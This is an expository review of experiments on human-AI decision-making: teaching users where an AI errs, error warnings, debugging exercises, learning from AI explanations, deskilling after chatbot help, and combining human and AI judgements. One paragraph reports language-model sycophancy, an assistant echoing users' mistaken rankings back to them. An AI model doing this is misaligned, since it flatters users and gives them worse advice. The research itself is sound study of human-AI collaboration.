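MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reported that people did worse if they received recommendations without training. Mozannar says there that people get confused and don't like being told what to do. The evidence for this harm is weak, however. On the exam questions, recommendations alone lowered accuracy by five points, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the road images, people given only recommendations scored four points higher than people given neither recommendations nor training.

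### Warnings beside the prediction

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried a simpler method. When a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, they showed a short message next to its prediction, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Participants saw these messages while making decisions, without a training phase beforehand.

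The researchers recruited 225 online workers for three tasks. Each task had 25 people in each of three conditions: no AI, an AI, and an AI with warnings. Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers simulated the AI and told participants it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases. It made one mistake on 20 ordinary cases, three on five cases from one group where it was weak, and four on five cases from another.

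| Task | Weak groups | Gain from AI with warnings, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant gain |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points |

The gains for reviews and birds combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the warnings. Comparing the two groups that had the AI isolates the effect of the warnings, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks. With 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

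The warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people who had no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw the warnings did about as well as people without the AI. In the bird task, people with both the AI and the warnings did better than either the AI or unaided people. On satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help and noticed most of the AI's errors themselves, so the warnings made little difference.

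On the hotel reviews, which came from the same collection as those in the tutorials about "Chicago", the warnings did not significantly improve people's judgements of the cases that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do when the AI was probably wrong. But a review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is 20% accurate on some kind of review, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted every prediction without a warning and reversed every prediction with one would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, four more than the AI. Few people seem to have realized this. Many participants in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment also ignored a reversed signal instead of using it.

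The improvement on reviews came mainly from cases without a warning, where people who saw warnings on other cases accepted more of the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors are confined to known groups. It would also be reasonable for people to assume that the AI is probably right when there is no warning. That assumption was safe here because the AI was 95% accurate on those cases. If the developers had missed one of the weak groups, it would have led people to accept the AI's errors in that group with more confidence than before.

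Cabrera and colleagues argue that known weaknesses can be hard to fix, because the data needed is often expensive to collect and repairs can cause new failures elsewhere. They add that developers can issue new descriptions with each update to tell users where the new errors are.

### Debugging a fake-review classifier

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) let people examine an AI's mistakes instead of describing the mistakes to them. They expected people who had looked for faults in a classifier to judge it more accurately and rely on it more appropriately.

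Their 234 participants judged ten hotel reviews, did the exercises, and judged ten more. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with ten highlighted words, and could then change their own. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten, but participants didn't know its accuracy and received no feedback on these reviews.

The exercises consisted of eight further reviews, four of which the AI got wrong. Participants decided whether the AI's answer was right and corrected the highlights they thought were wrong, for example by changing a word from "deceptive" to "neutral". They then learned whether the AI had been right and which corrections they had missed. One group of 59 saw the exercises in random order, one of 60 saw the AI's successes first, and one of 58 saw its failures first. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews without correcting highlights or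 receiving feedback.

The feedback on the highlights was not always sound, because the researchers had written the "right" highlights themselves, based on the guidelines from the earlier tutorials. In one exercise, participants were told that the AI had wrongly counted "I" as a sign of a fake review. But in the original data that this collection expanded, writers of fake reviews used "I" more often than real guests did.

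| Before → after the exercises | All debugging groups | Failures first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 68% → 66% | 71% → 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

People became less willing to accept the AI's good advice and, on average, no better at resisting its bad advice. Accepting every AI answer would have given them a score of 80%.

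The fall in accuracy was significant, but the changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, one of which had done no debugging, so the exercises may not have caused the fall. The sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, and people may have been getting tired. The order of the exercises had no significant effect either. In the group that saw the successes first, 14 people scored at least 80% on the last ten reviews without simply copying the AI, compared with nine in each of the other debugging groups and 11 in the control group.

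### Why trust can fall too far

If the exercises did reduce trust, the failures may have made a bad first impression. He and colleagues emphasize this explanation, since the decline was clearest among people who saw the failures first. They also suggest that correcting the highlights made the AI's reasoning seem less believable.

The choice of exercises probably mattered too. The AI was right on 80% of the test reviews but on only half of the exercises, and participants got feedback only on the exercises. Under the formula that Biswas and colleagues used, a person who starts with an estimate of 80%, weighted as ten observations, should lower it to 67% after four successes and four failures. Her distrust is a sensible response to an unrepresentative sample, unless she knows that the teacher deliberately chose so many errors. A teacher could prevent this distrust by stating the AI's overall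 accuracy and explaining how the examples were picked.

The exercises also gave people no way to limit their distrust to the right cases, because the researchers had chosen at random which of the AI's answers were wrong. A worker who learns that an AI fails on questions about plants can still trust it about football, but one who learns only that it sometimes fails can do little except trust it less on everything. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person alone is right 55% of the time, she gets on average 2.5 fewer answers right for every ten more that she overrules at random.

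Many participants also underestimated the AI from the start. After the first ten reviews, they estimated on average that the AI had been right on 5.8 and that they had got 6.6 right with its help. The participants with the lowest scores underestimated the AI the most.

Experiments with language models suggest that people lose trust in an AI more easily than they gain it. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an AI adviser in the early rounds, and that their reliance fell after evidence of errors but rose little after successes. If this pattern is general, teaching people about an AI's weaknesses will lower their trust more than teaching them about its strengths will restore it.

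Lower trust is not always a mistake, though. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, a person who expected the AI to keep failing at the rate she had seen, and who didn't mind risk, should have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 after five. People bid far less than 45 cents for the better tool, but the extra errors also lowered their average bid by only six cents instead of 20. (They had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, and may have allowed for their own mistakes.)

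Other kinds of help can also change how much people trust an AI without improving how well they judge its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice, with and without explanations and a breakdown by type of data. The share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately rose from 61.8% with the plainest format to 66.9% with the fullest. But the formats only changed how often people followed the AI, not how well they told its good advice from its bad. Following it more often improved the results because overruling it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

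### What the teacher has to know

Debugging exercises require the least knowledge about an AI's errors. The teacher needs only a few cases where someone has checked the AI's answers, but can then teach little more than that the AI is fallible. To write a warning, the teacher must already have found a group of cases that the AI handles poorly, measured its accuracy on them and found a way to recognize new ones. Reviews with many exclamation marks are easy to recognize, but reviews by people who have never seen the hotel are harder. IntegrAI doesn't require anyone to know the pattern of errors in advance, but it does need enough cases with known answers and records of how people handled them. For the road images, the researchers had records for 400 cases and used statistical models to estimate how people would have handled the rest.

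Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined whether software can find patterns that are worth teaching, and why the lessons on exam questions had failed. They describe each group of questions by two numbers:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all the AI's errors}},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{correct answers in the group}}$$

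If a group has high coverage, a warning about it would apply to many of the errors, and if it also has a high error ratio, the warning would rarely be a false alarm. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI gets at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

When the researchers sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required, they found five such groups for GPT-3.5, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. They found only one for the more capable GPT-4o, with 11.2%, so someone who had learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of the model's errors.

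IntegrAI was not good at finding these groups. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), its descriptions scored at most 3.25, and a score of 3 meant a description left out important details. A simpler method, which gave a language model all the AI's errors and asked what they had in common, often scored closer to 4. Poor rules may therefore be part of why the lessons didn't help.

Another possible reason is that the original experiment measured only final accuracy, which also depends on how well people answer without the AI. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after they studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 people anticipated the AI's failures better, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant.

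This result is encouraging but limited. The questions were the same both times and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

The share of correct judgements about the AI rose from 13% to 87% on global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People had apparently applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit, which can make even an accurate description harmful.

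Other recent training for users of language models teaches general habits instead of particular errors. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. Such habits can also change the advice itself, because a language model's errors depend partly on what its user writes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People did this before and after training in how to write instructions for the assistant, some of which dealt with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. After the training, the assistant repeated people's mistaken rankings less often and gave better advice, but its advice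 still included some of their mistakes.

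## Learning from AI advice without being taught: nutrition comparisons

People often learn at work without being taught. A junior accountant who asks a colleague how to record an unusual payment may not have to ask next time. Gajos and Mamykina wanted to know whether people also learn this way from an AI's advice. If they do, people who work with an AI could gradually get better at noticing its mistakes without any onboarding.

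To find out whether people learn from AI advice, researchers have to measure learning separately from performance with help. Performance with help is how well people decide while they can see the AI's advice. Learning is how much better they decide afterwards, on new cases, without the advice. Someone who copies every answer from a perfect AI performs perfectly with help but may have learned nothing.

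### The meal quiz

Gajos and Mamykina asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. People answered three questions on each of eight facts, with questions on different facts mixed together. The first question on a fact measured what the person already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third measured learning.

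Each participant met three kinds of help, on different facts:

- With minimal feedback, they answered alone and then read "Correct" or "Not quite".
- With explanation feedback, they answered alone, learned whether they were right, and read the relevant fact.
- With AI help, they received advice from a simulated "Meal Assistant", whose explanation was the same sentence as in the explanation feedback. They were not told whether their answer was right.

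The researchers measured improvement as a share of the room for improvement. If $a$ is the share of first questions a person got right and $b$ is the share of later ones, the "normalized change" is

$$c=\begin{cases}\dfrac{b-a}{1-a} & \text{if } b>a\\[2mm] \dfrac{b-a}{a} & \text{if } b<a\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } b=a\end{cases}$$

Comparing the first questions with the second gives the immediate benefit of the help, and comparing the first with the third gives learning.

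The eight facts were spread over three kinds of help, so each person's score for one kind came from only two or three facts and was very noisy. The measure also tends to be above zero even when nobody learns. A person who has a 70% chance of getting any question right, and answers two questions each time, will average about 0.08 by luck. It is therefore more useful to compare scores with those for minimal feedback, from which earlier research suggested people learn hardly anything, than with zero.

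### Three ways to give the same advice

In the first experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together with the question. In the second, they chose a meal first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their minds. In the third, they saw only the explanation before choosing. For example, they might read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates and have to work out which meal to choose.

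| AI help | People | Benefit: AI help | Benefit: minimal feedback | Learning: AI help | Learning: minimal feedback | Learning: explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, before choosing | 251 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after a first choice | 268 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation alone, before choosing | 221 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

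All three designs helped people while the advice was available, with effect sizes of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.31 compared with minimal feedback (0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). The explanation alone was the only design that produced significantly more learning than minimal feedback, with an effect size of 0.23. In the other two experiments, the difference in learning was close to zero.

Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn in the second experiment too, because committing to an answer should make them curious about the AI's reasons. They repeated the third experiment with 300 new volunteers (the paper also gives the number as 270), and every difference that was significant the first time was significant again.

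### Why only one design taught anything

Gajos and Mamykina propose that people learn when they have to work out the answer from the explanation. If they also see a recommendation, they can accept or reject it without thinking about the reason. The idea came partly from navigation research. People who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also had turn-by-turn arrows, and they learned more about the area.

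This comparison calls for caution because people weren't randomly assigned to see the explanation with or without a recommendation. They were in different experiments, which recruited different kinds of participants. Unpaid volunteers made up 86% of the first sample but 16% of the third, which consisted mostly of paid online workers. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the replication used only volunteers. The two kinds of feedback also produced similar amounts of learning in all three experiments, which suggests the samples were about equally able to learn.

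The screens also differed. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two, so people in the third may simply have been more likely to notice the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina reply that explanation feedback taught people just as much without arrows.

That reply is reasonable, but explanation feedback is also a problem for their own account. People who received it had already answered and been told whether they were right, so they had nothing left to work out, yet they learned as much as those who saw the explanation alone. In the second experiment, people saw the same sentence, also after making a choice, but showed no measurable learning.

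Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback than to optional advice, or trust a human expert more than an AI. Distrust of the AI can't fully explain this, since people did learn from its explanations when they came without a recommendation. A simpler explanation may be that people learn the fact whenever they read the sentence properly, and that a recommendation gives them a reason to skip it. People who have just read "Not quite" want to know why, but a recommendation for the other meal lets them decide without reading further.

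On this view, getting people to read the explanation would be enough for them to learn, even with the recommendation beside it. Researchers could test this by asking people a short question about the explanation before they choose. This matters in practice because a hospital or bank may not want to withhold its system's recommendations.

There is some evidence that mental effort played a part in learning. In the third experiment and its replication, people who said they enjoy demanding thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26). The two groups learned about equally from feedback.

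The lesson was also very small. Half of the paid workers finished the quiz within six minutes, so the final question on a fact tested whether they remembered one sentence from a few minutes earlier. The explanations were brief and relevant to the choice between the two meals. The blue highlights in the fake-review experiments also left the decision to readers, but gave no reason they could use. Because the Meal Assistant was always right, the experiments can't show what happens when an explanation is false. People who study explanations closely might then learn the AI's mistakes.

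### Making people think first

The second experiment borrowed its design from research on overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals.

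Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the advice. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses serve the same purpose.

| Finding the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with an obstacle |
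|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance by a quarter, but on meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with an obstacle also made less use of the good advice. The AI was right on three meals in four, and the figures imply that people got about 72% of those meals right with immediate advice and about 67% with an obstacle.

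This study did not measure learning. Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment did, and found no learning when people chose first. They suggest that this design may make people hold on to what they already know instead of combining it with information from the AI. That would help people reject a bad recommendation without making them better at recognizing bad recommendations later.

### Explaining why the person's likely answer is wrong

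*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found that people who see a recommendation can still learn and improve. Its 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people. For example, they had to pick the best of seven exercises for Natalie, who is 62 and not very active, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities.

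An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice, Pilates. A contrastive explanation began with the exercise many people would choose, resistance training, and explained only why Pilates was better: it does more for flexibility, although resistance training builds more muscle. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model trained on the answers of people who had worked without help. A second contrastive version compared the AI's choice with a random exercise, and a third compared it with the participant's own first choice.

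Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned help, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The scores on the last five questions are adjusted for how well people did on the first five:

| Help on the 14 middle questions | Correct on the last five | Accepted the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Recommendation, ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
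| Recommendation, contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Recommendation, contrast with the person's first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Recommendation, contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation, by about a third of a standard deviation. While they had the AI's help, they were about as accurate with either explanation. It is less certain that predicting people's mistakes caused the gain in learning, because the advantage over a random contrast could be due to chance.

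Even the ordinary explanation may have taught people something. The seven-point gain over no help was significant before correction for multiple comparisons, but not after. However, the researchers removed people with very low scores only from the groups that had an AI, which could have made those groups look better compared with the group without one. This doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation in the same way.

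The result doesn't fit easily with the meal experiments, where people who saw contrastive explanations with a recommendation did not learn. The meal explanations were contrastive because a sentence that favours one of two meals also counts against the other. Repetition might account for the difference. People saw each fact explained once in the meal quiz, while the exercise task returned to the same seven exercises 14 times, giving people many more chances to notice that Pilates is good for flexibility.

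The last column of the table matters most for the question of when to overrule an AI. The people who learned most about exercise accepted the AI's wrong answers as often as everyone else. This may be partly because the researchers made each wrong answer the exercise that untrained people would be most likely to pick, so many participants would have chosen it without the AI's advice. Participants were also still learning at the time. But knowing more about a task evidently doesn't make people sceptical of the AI straight away.

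There is also no dependable way yet to make people learn from an AI's advice. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a program chose among four kinds of help for each exercise question, including an explanation alone. Training it to maximize accuracy worked in both experiments, which had 316 and 964 people. Training it to maximize learning helped people learn more than the accuracy version did only in the smaller experiment, and only if they didn't enjoy demanding thinking. The researchers attributed this partly to a lack of methods that reliably help people learn.

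### When the helper is a chatbot

A classifier gives every user the same label, and users can't learn from it unless someone adds an explanation. A chatbot readily explains its answers, responds to the user's reasoning, and can give anything from a hint to a complete solution. Users can therefore learn much more from a chatbot, but it can also do much more of the work for them, and they usually decide how much it does.

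Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people learn from such conversations. They recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed three sessions, two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants:

1. judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake;
2. discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again;
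3. judged new items alone.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. It was given each participant's answer and tried to change it if it was wrong. The researchers had removed the six items that the system misjudged, so, like the Meal Assistant, it was meant to always be right. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and accuracy on the discussed items rose by 21 percentage points on average.

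Over the weeks, people's accuracy on the new items in step 3 fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, which people increasingly took to be real. In step 1, before any conversation, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. So people had not become better at judging news, even after two earlier sessions with an expert helper.

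It is much less clear that the chatbot made them worse. The study had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items could have caused the decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge the missing group and mention fatigue as a possible cause. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* compared the final score with performance "before the study started", but people made those earlier judgements after their first conversations. The declines in steps 1 and 3 also differ by 8.5 points, a gap that could easily arise by chance given the published margins of error.

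### Losing practice and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did include people who never had an AI. In three experiments with 1,222 people, the researchers randomly gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar, then removed it without warning. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone then did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

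| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI before | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left the weakest people in the AI group but not in the other. For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the AI appeared and used that score instead. The gap shrank from 17 points to six. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no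 longer was.

In all three experiments, skipped problems made up about half of the gap and wrong answers made up the rest. People may have skipped a problem because they couldn't solve it or because they didn't want to make the effort. Liu and colleagues emphasize the second possibility and suggest that quick answers make unaided work seem slower and harder than before. Nobody lost money by skipping, so people probably persisted less than they would in an exam or at work.

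"Hurts" in the title means that people did worse than those who had practised. In the second experiment, the group without AI had worked through 11 fraction problems and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. People who copied answers from the AI missed this practice, so they could do worse in the test without having lost any ability. The recommendations in the meal quiz may have done no measurable harm because, on the facts with minimal feedback, the same people got only one more question of unaided practice, and that kind of practice taught them little. Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading task, because five passages are unlikely to improve anyone's reading much, but that was also the smallest experiment.

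People's results seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The 12% who had ignored it solved 89%. The groups scored similarly on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems, and people who choose to do their own work may be more determined to begin with.

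Rani and colleagues also looked for kinds of conversation that helped people learn. People whose chatbot had asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they had done slightly worse while it was helping them. This is weak evidence, because the researchers examined up to 21 features and this correlation only just reached statistical significance.

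Other experiments from 2026 suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people solving logic puzzles requested help more often when it was made cheaper, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* used a board game. Among 97 people, those who did better with an AI's help tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31. People who had often explained their own thinking to the AI did better alone than people who had never had its help. On average, people who had been helped had no reliable advantage when playing alone over those who hadn't, but they rated their unaided play as more successful.

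Changing the chatbot's behaviour may limit the damage. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on how they were using a chatbot made them hand over less of their thinking to it. It adds that earlier chatbots designed to withhold answers had prevented losses but not yet made people better than those who practised without AI.

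## How the results compare with the best achievable combination

People learned something in each of the four main experiments, but the researchers taught different things, made different comparisons and kept score in different ways:

| | Defective objects | Question answering | Fake reviews | Nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people could learn | Where the AI errs | Where the AI errs | The signs a model uses | Facts about food |
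| The AI | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Simulated, always right |
| AI's answer visible at test | Yes | Only to the untaught group | In some conditions | No |
| Feedback | After every decision | During training | During training | None with AI help |
| Compared with | Perfect knowledge of the AI's errors | No teaching, AI's answer visible | No tutorial | Minimal feedback |
| Measure | Regret | F1 | Accuracy | Normalized change |
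| Main result | Regret fell with practice | 58.2 against 57.6 | 4.6 points higher without help, 8.7 with highlights | 0.34 against 0.14 with the explanation alone |

These results can't be meaningfully averaged because they use different measures. In the defective-object game, people with different accuracy can earn the same amount. With an 80% accurate Marvin, someone who accepts every label gets 80% of them right and someone who always presses "compute" gets them all right, yet both only break even. Someone who guesses will get about 50% accuracy on hotel reviews but an F1 score close to zero on questions about Wikipedia passages. Normalized change measures learning and leaves out how people do while they have help, whereas regret measures only how they do while they have help.

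Statisticians often divide each result by its standard deviation to make results comparable. That would put all four results on one scale, but their average would still mix knowledge of an AI's mistakes with knowledge of nutrition.

### How close people came to the ceiling

It is more useful to compare each result with a ceiling, such as the best score people could have reached with the same AI, and to work out how much of the gap they closed:

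$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with teaching}-\text{score without it}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{score without it}}$$

For the defective objects, the best achievable result is known exactly, because regret measures how far players fall short of someone who knows the error boundary. The players whom Bansal and colleagues kept in their analysis eventually matched that result when Marvin's errors were one-sided, but made the best choice only about half the time when the errors were two-sided.

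For question answering, the ceiling can only be an estimate, because Mozannar and colleagues did not measure how well people answer without the AI. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions. Someone who deferred on exactly those seven would have had to answer the other eight alone. If they scored 67.6 on these, as the group with greedy examples did on the questions they chose to answer themselves, their total would have been

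$$\frac{7}{15}\times 100+\frac{8}{15}\times 67.6\approx 83$$

The group scored 58. The true ceiling may be lower than 83, because people probably kept the questions they found easier. If they had scored only 57.6 on the AI's eight mistakes, as the untaught workers did on the questions they answered themselves, the ceiling would be 77. Even if they could not have answered any of the questions they wrongly left to the AI, the ceiling would be about 64.

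If 67.6 is right, people who deferred to the AI as often as this group, but at random, would have scored 56. Knowing something about the AI therefore gained the group about two points out of a possible 27. The same assumption also implies that the group would have scored nine points higher by never using the AI.

For fake reviews, it is harder to say what the ceiling should be. There are only two possible answers, so someone who knew exactly when the model was wrong could reverse its mistakes and score 100%. Nobody could know that from reading the reviews. The model's own accuracy is a more modest target:

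| Highlights on the screen | No tutorial | Tutorial | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 59.2% (average of five) | 86.3% | 15% |
| Linear model | 64.1% | 72.8% | 86.3% | 39% |
| BERT, attention | 54.1% | 58.2% | 90.9% | 11% |
| BERT, LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% | 90.9% | 18% |

Training with the linear model's highlights closed 8.7 of 22.2 points, or 39% of the gap. Measured against a perfect score, it closed 24%.

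In the nutrition experiment, the best achievable score was 100%, so normalized change needs no conversion. Normalized change was about 0.20 higher with the explanation alone than with minimal feedback.

### Which pairs beat both partners

A person and an AI together can close much of the gap without reaching complementary performance. The nutrition experiment used a perfect AI, so complementary performance was impossible. On fake reviews, people given every kind of help reached 74%, well above unaided people but well below the model. In question answering, the taught group beat the AI's score of 46.7, but it is not known whether they did better than they would have alone.

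The defective-object game with an 80% accurate Marvin is the clearest case of a person and an AI doing better together than either would alone. Neither the player nor Marvin would have made money alone, so players who reliably made money with Marvin's help outperformed both. These players had an easy rule to learn and got feedback after every decision.

### Combining separate judgements

A fixed rule can combine the answers instead of a person. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, breaks the tie. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person often doesn't need to vote.

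The analysis used ten existing datasets, with about 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending, to calculate what every possible pair of people would have decided. In all ten datasets, the method did better than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

The gain came from using a tie-breaker to settle disagreements between people and the AI. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a tie-breaker independently reached the same answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker agreed with them only 47% of the time. The method therefore accepts more of the AI's correct answers, but also more of its wrong ones. It did better overall because the AIs were right in 77%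 of cases.

In every 100 cases, the method avoided about 8.0 rejections of a correct AI answer but added about 2.7 acceptances of a wrong one. The advantage disappears if a wrong acceptance counts more than three times as much as a wrong rejection, and in Marvin's game it counted four times as much.

The method also uses more labour. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while people who received advice had no one else to consult. A fairer test would have given them a second opinion too.

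One of the ten sets came from Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake reviews. Separate judgements reached 68.5% accuracy, 6.65 points more than the roughly 62% people reached when shown the model's prediction. But people who also saw a statement of the model's accuracy did six points better than the separate judgements, and the model alone was right 87% of the time. The tie-breakers limited this method's accuracy, since people without help were right only 51% of the time.

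A formula shows how good the people have to be. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, each person's accuracy is $p$, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

$$pa+p^2(1-a)+(1-p)\,a\,p$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. This total is higher than $a$ only if

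$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time, people have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the method to beat the AI alone. For the review model, which is right 87% of the time, they would have to be right more than 72% of the time.

### Why people reject good predictions

Berger and colleagues separate two faults in the way people take advice. If $H$ is the share of correct advice that people accept when it contradicts them, $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

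$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and $c$ measures their general reluctance to take any. With the average rates of 34% and 20%, $d'$ is about 0.4 and $c$ about 0.6, so people judged the advice poorly and took too little of it. Lessons about where an AI errs are meant to raise $d'$, while telling people that the AI is usually right mostly lowers $c$.

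The reluctance might come from distrust of the AI or from overconfidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to separate the two with an online fact-checking experiment. They updated the paper in August 2026 with predictions for a newer AI. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after every statement. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

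| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |
| A statistical model that combines the AI's and people's estimates | 75.3% |

When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people who saw it did worse than if they had followed it. Between those values, they did better than the AI, and they judged 62% of the statements it rated at 50% correctly. Letting the AI decide the confident cases and people decide the rest therefore worked better than having either decide every case. Showing people the estimates for the cases they decided barely improved the results.

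To find out why people made poor use of the estimates, Agarwal and colleagues compared the way they combined evidence with Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, where true and false statements are equally common, a person's final estimate $p$ depends on the AI's estimate $x$ and on their own estimate $s$ before seeing it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\log\frac{x}{1-x}+c\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

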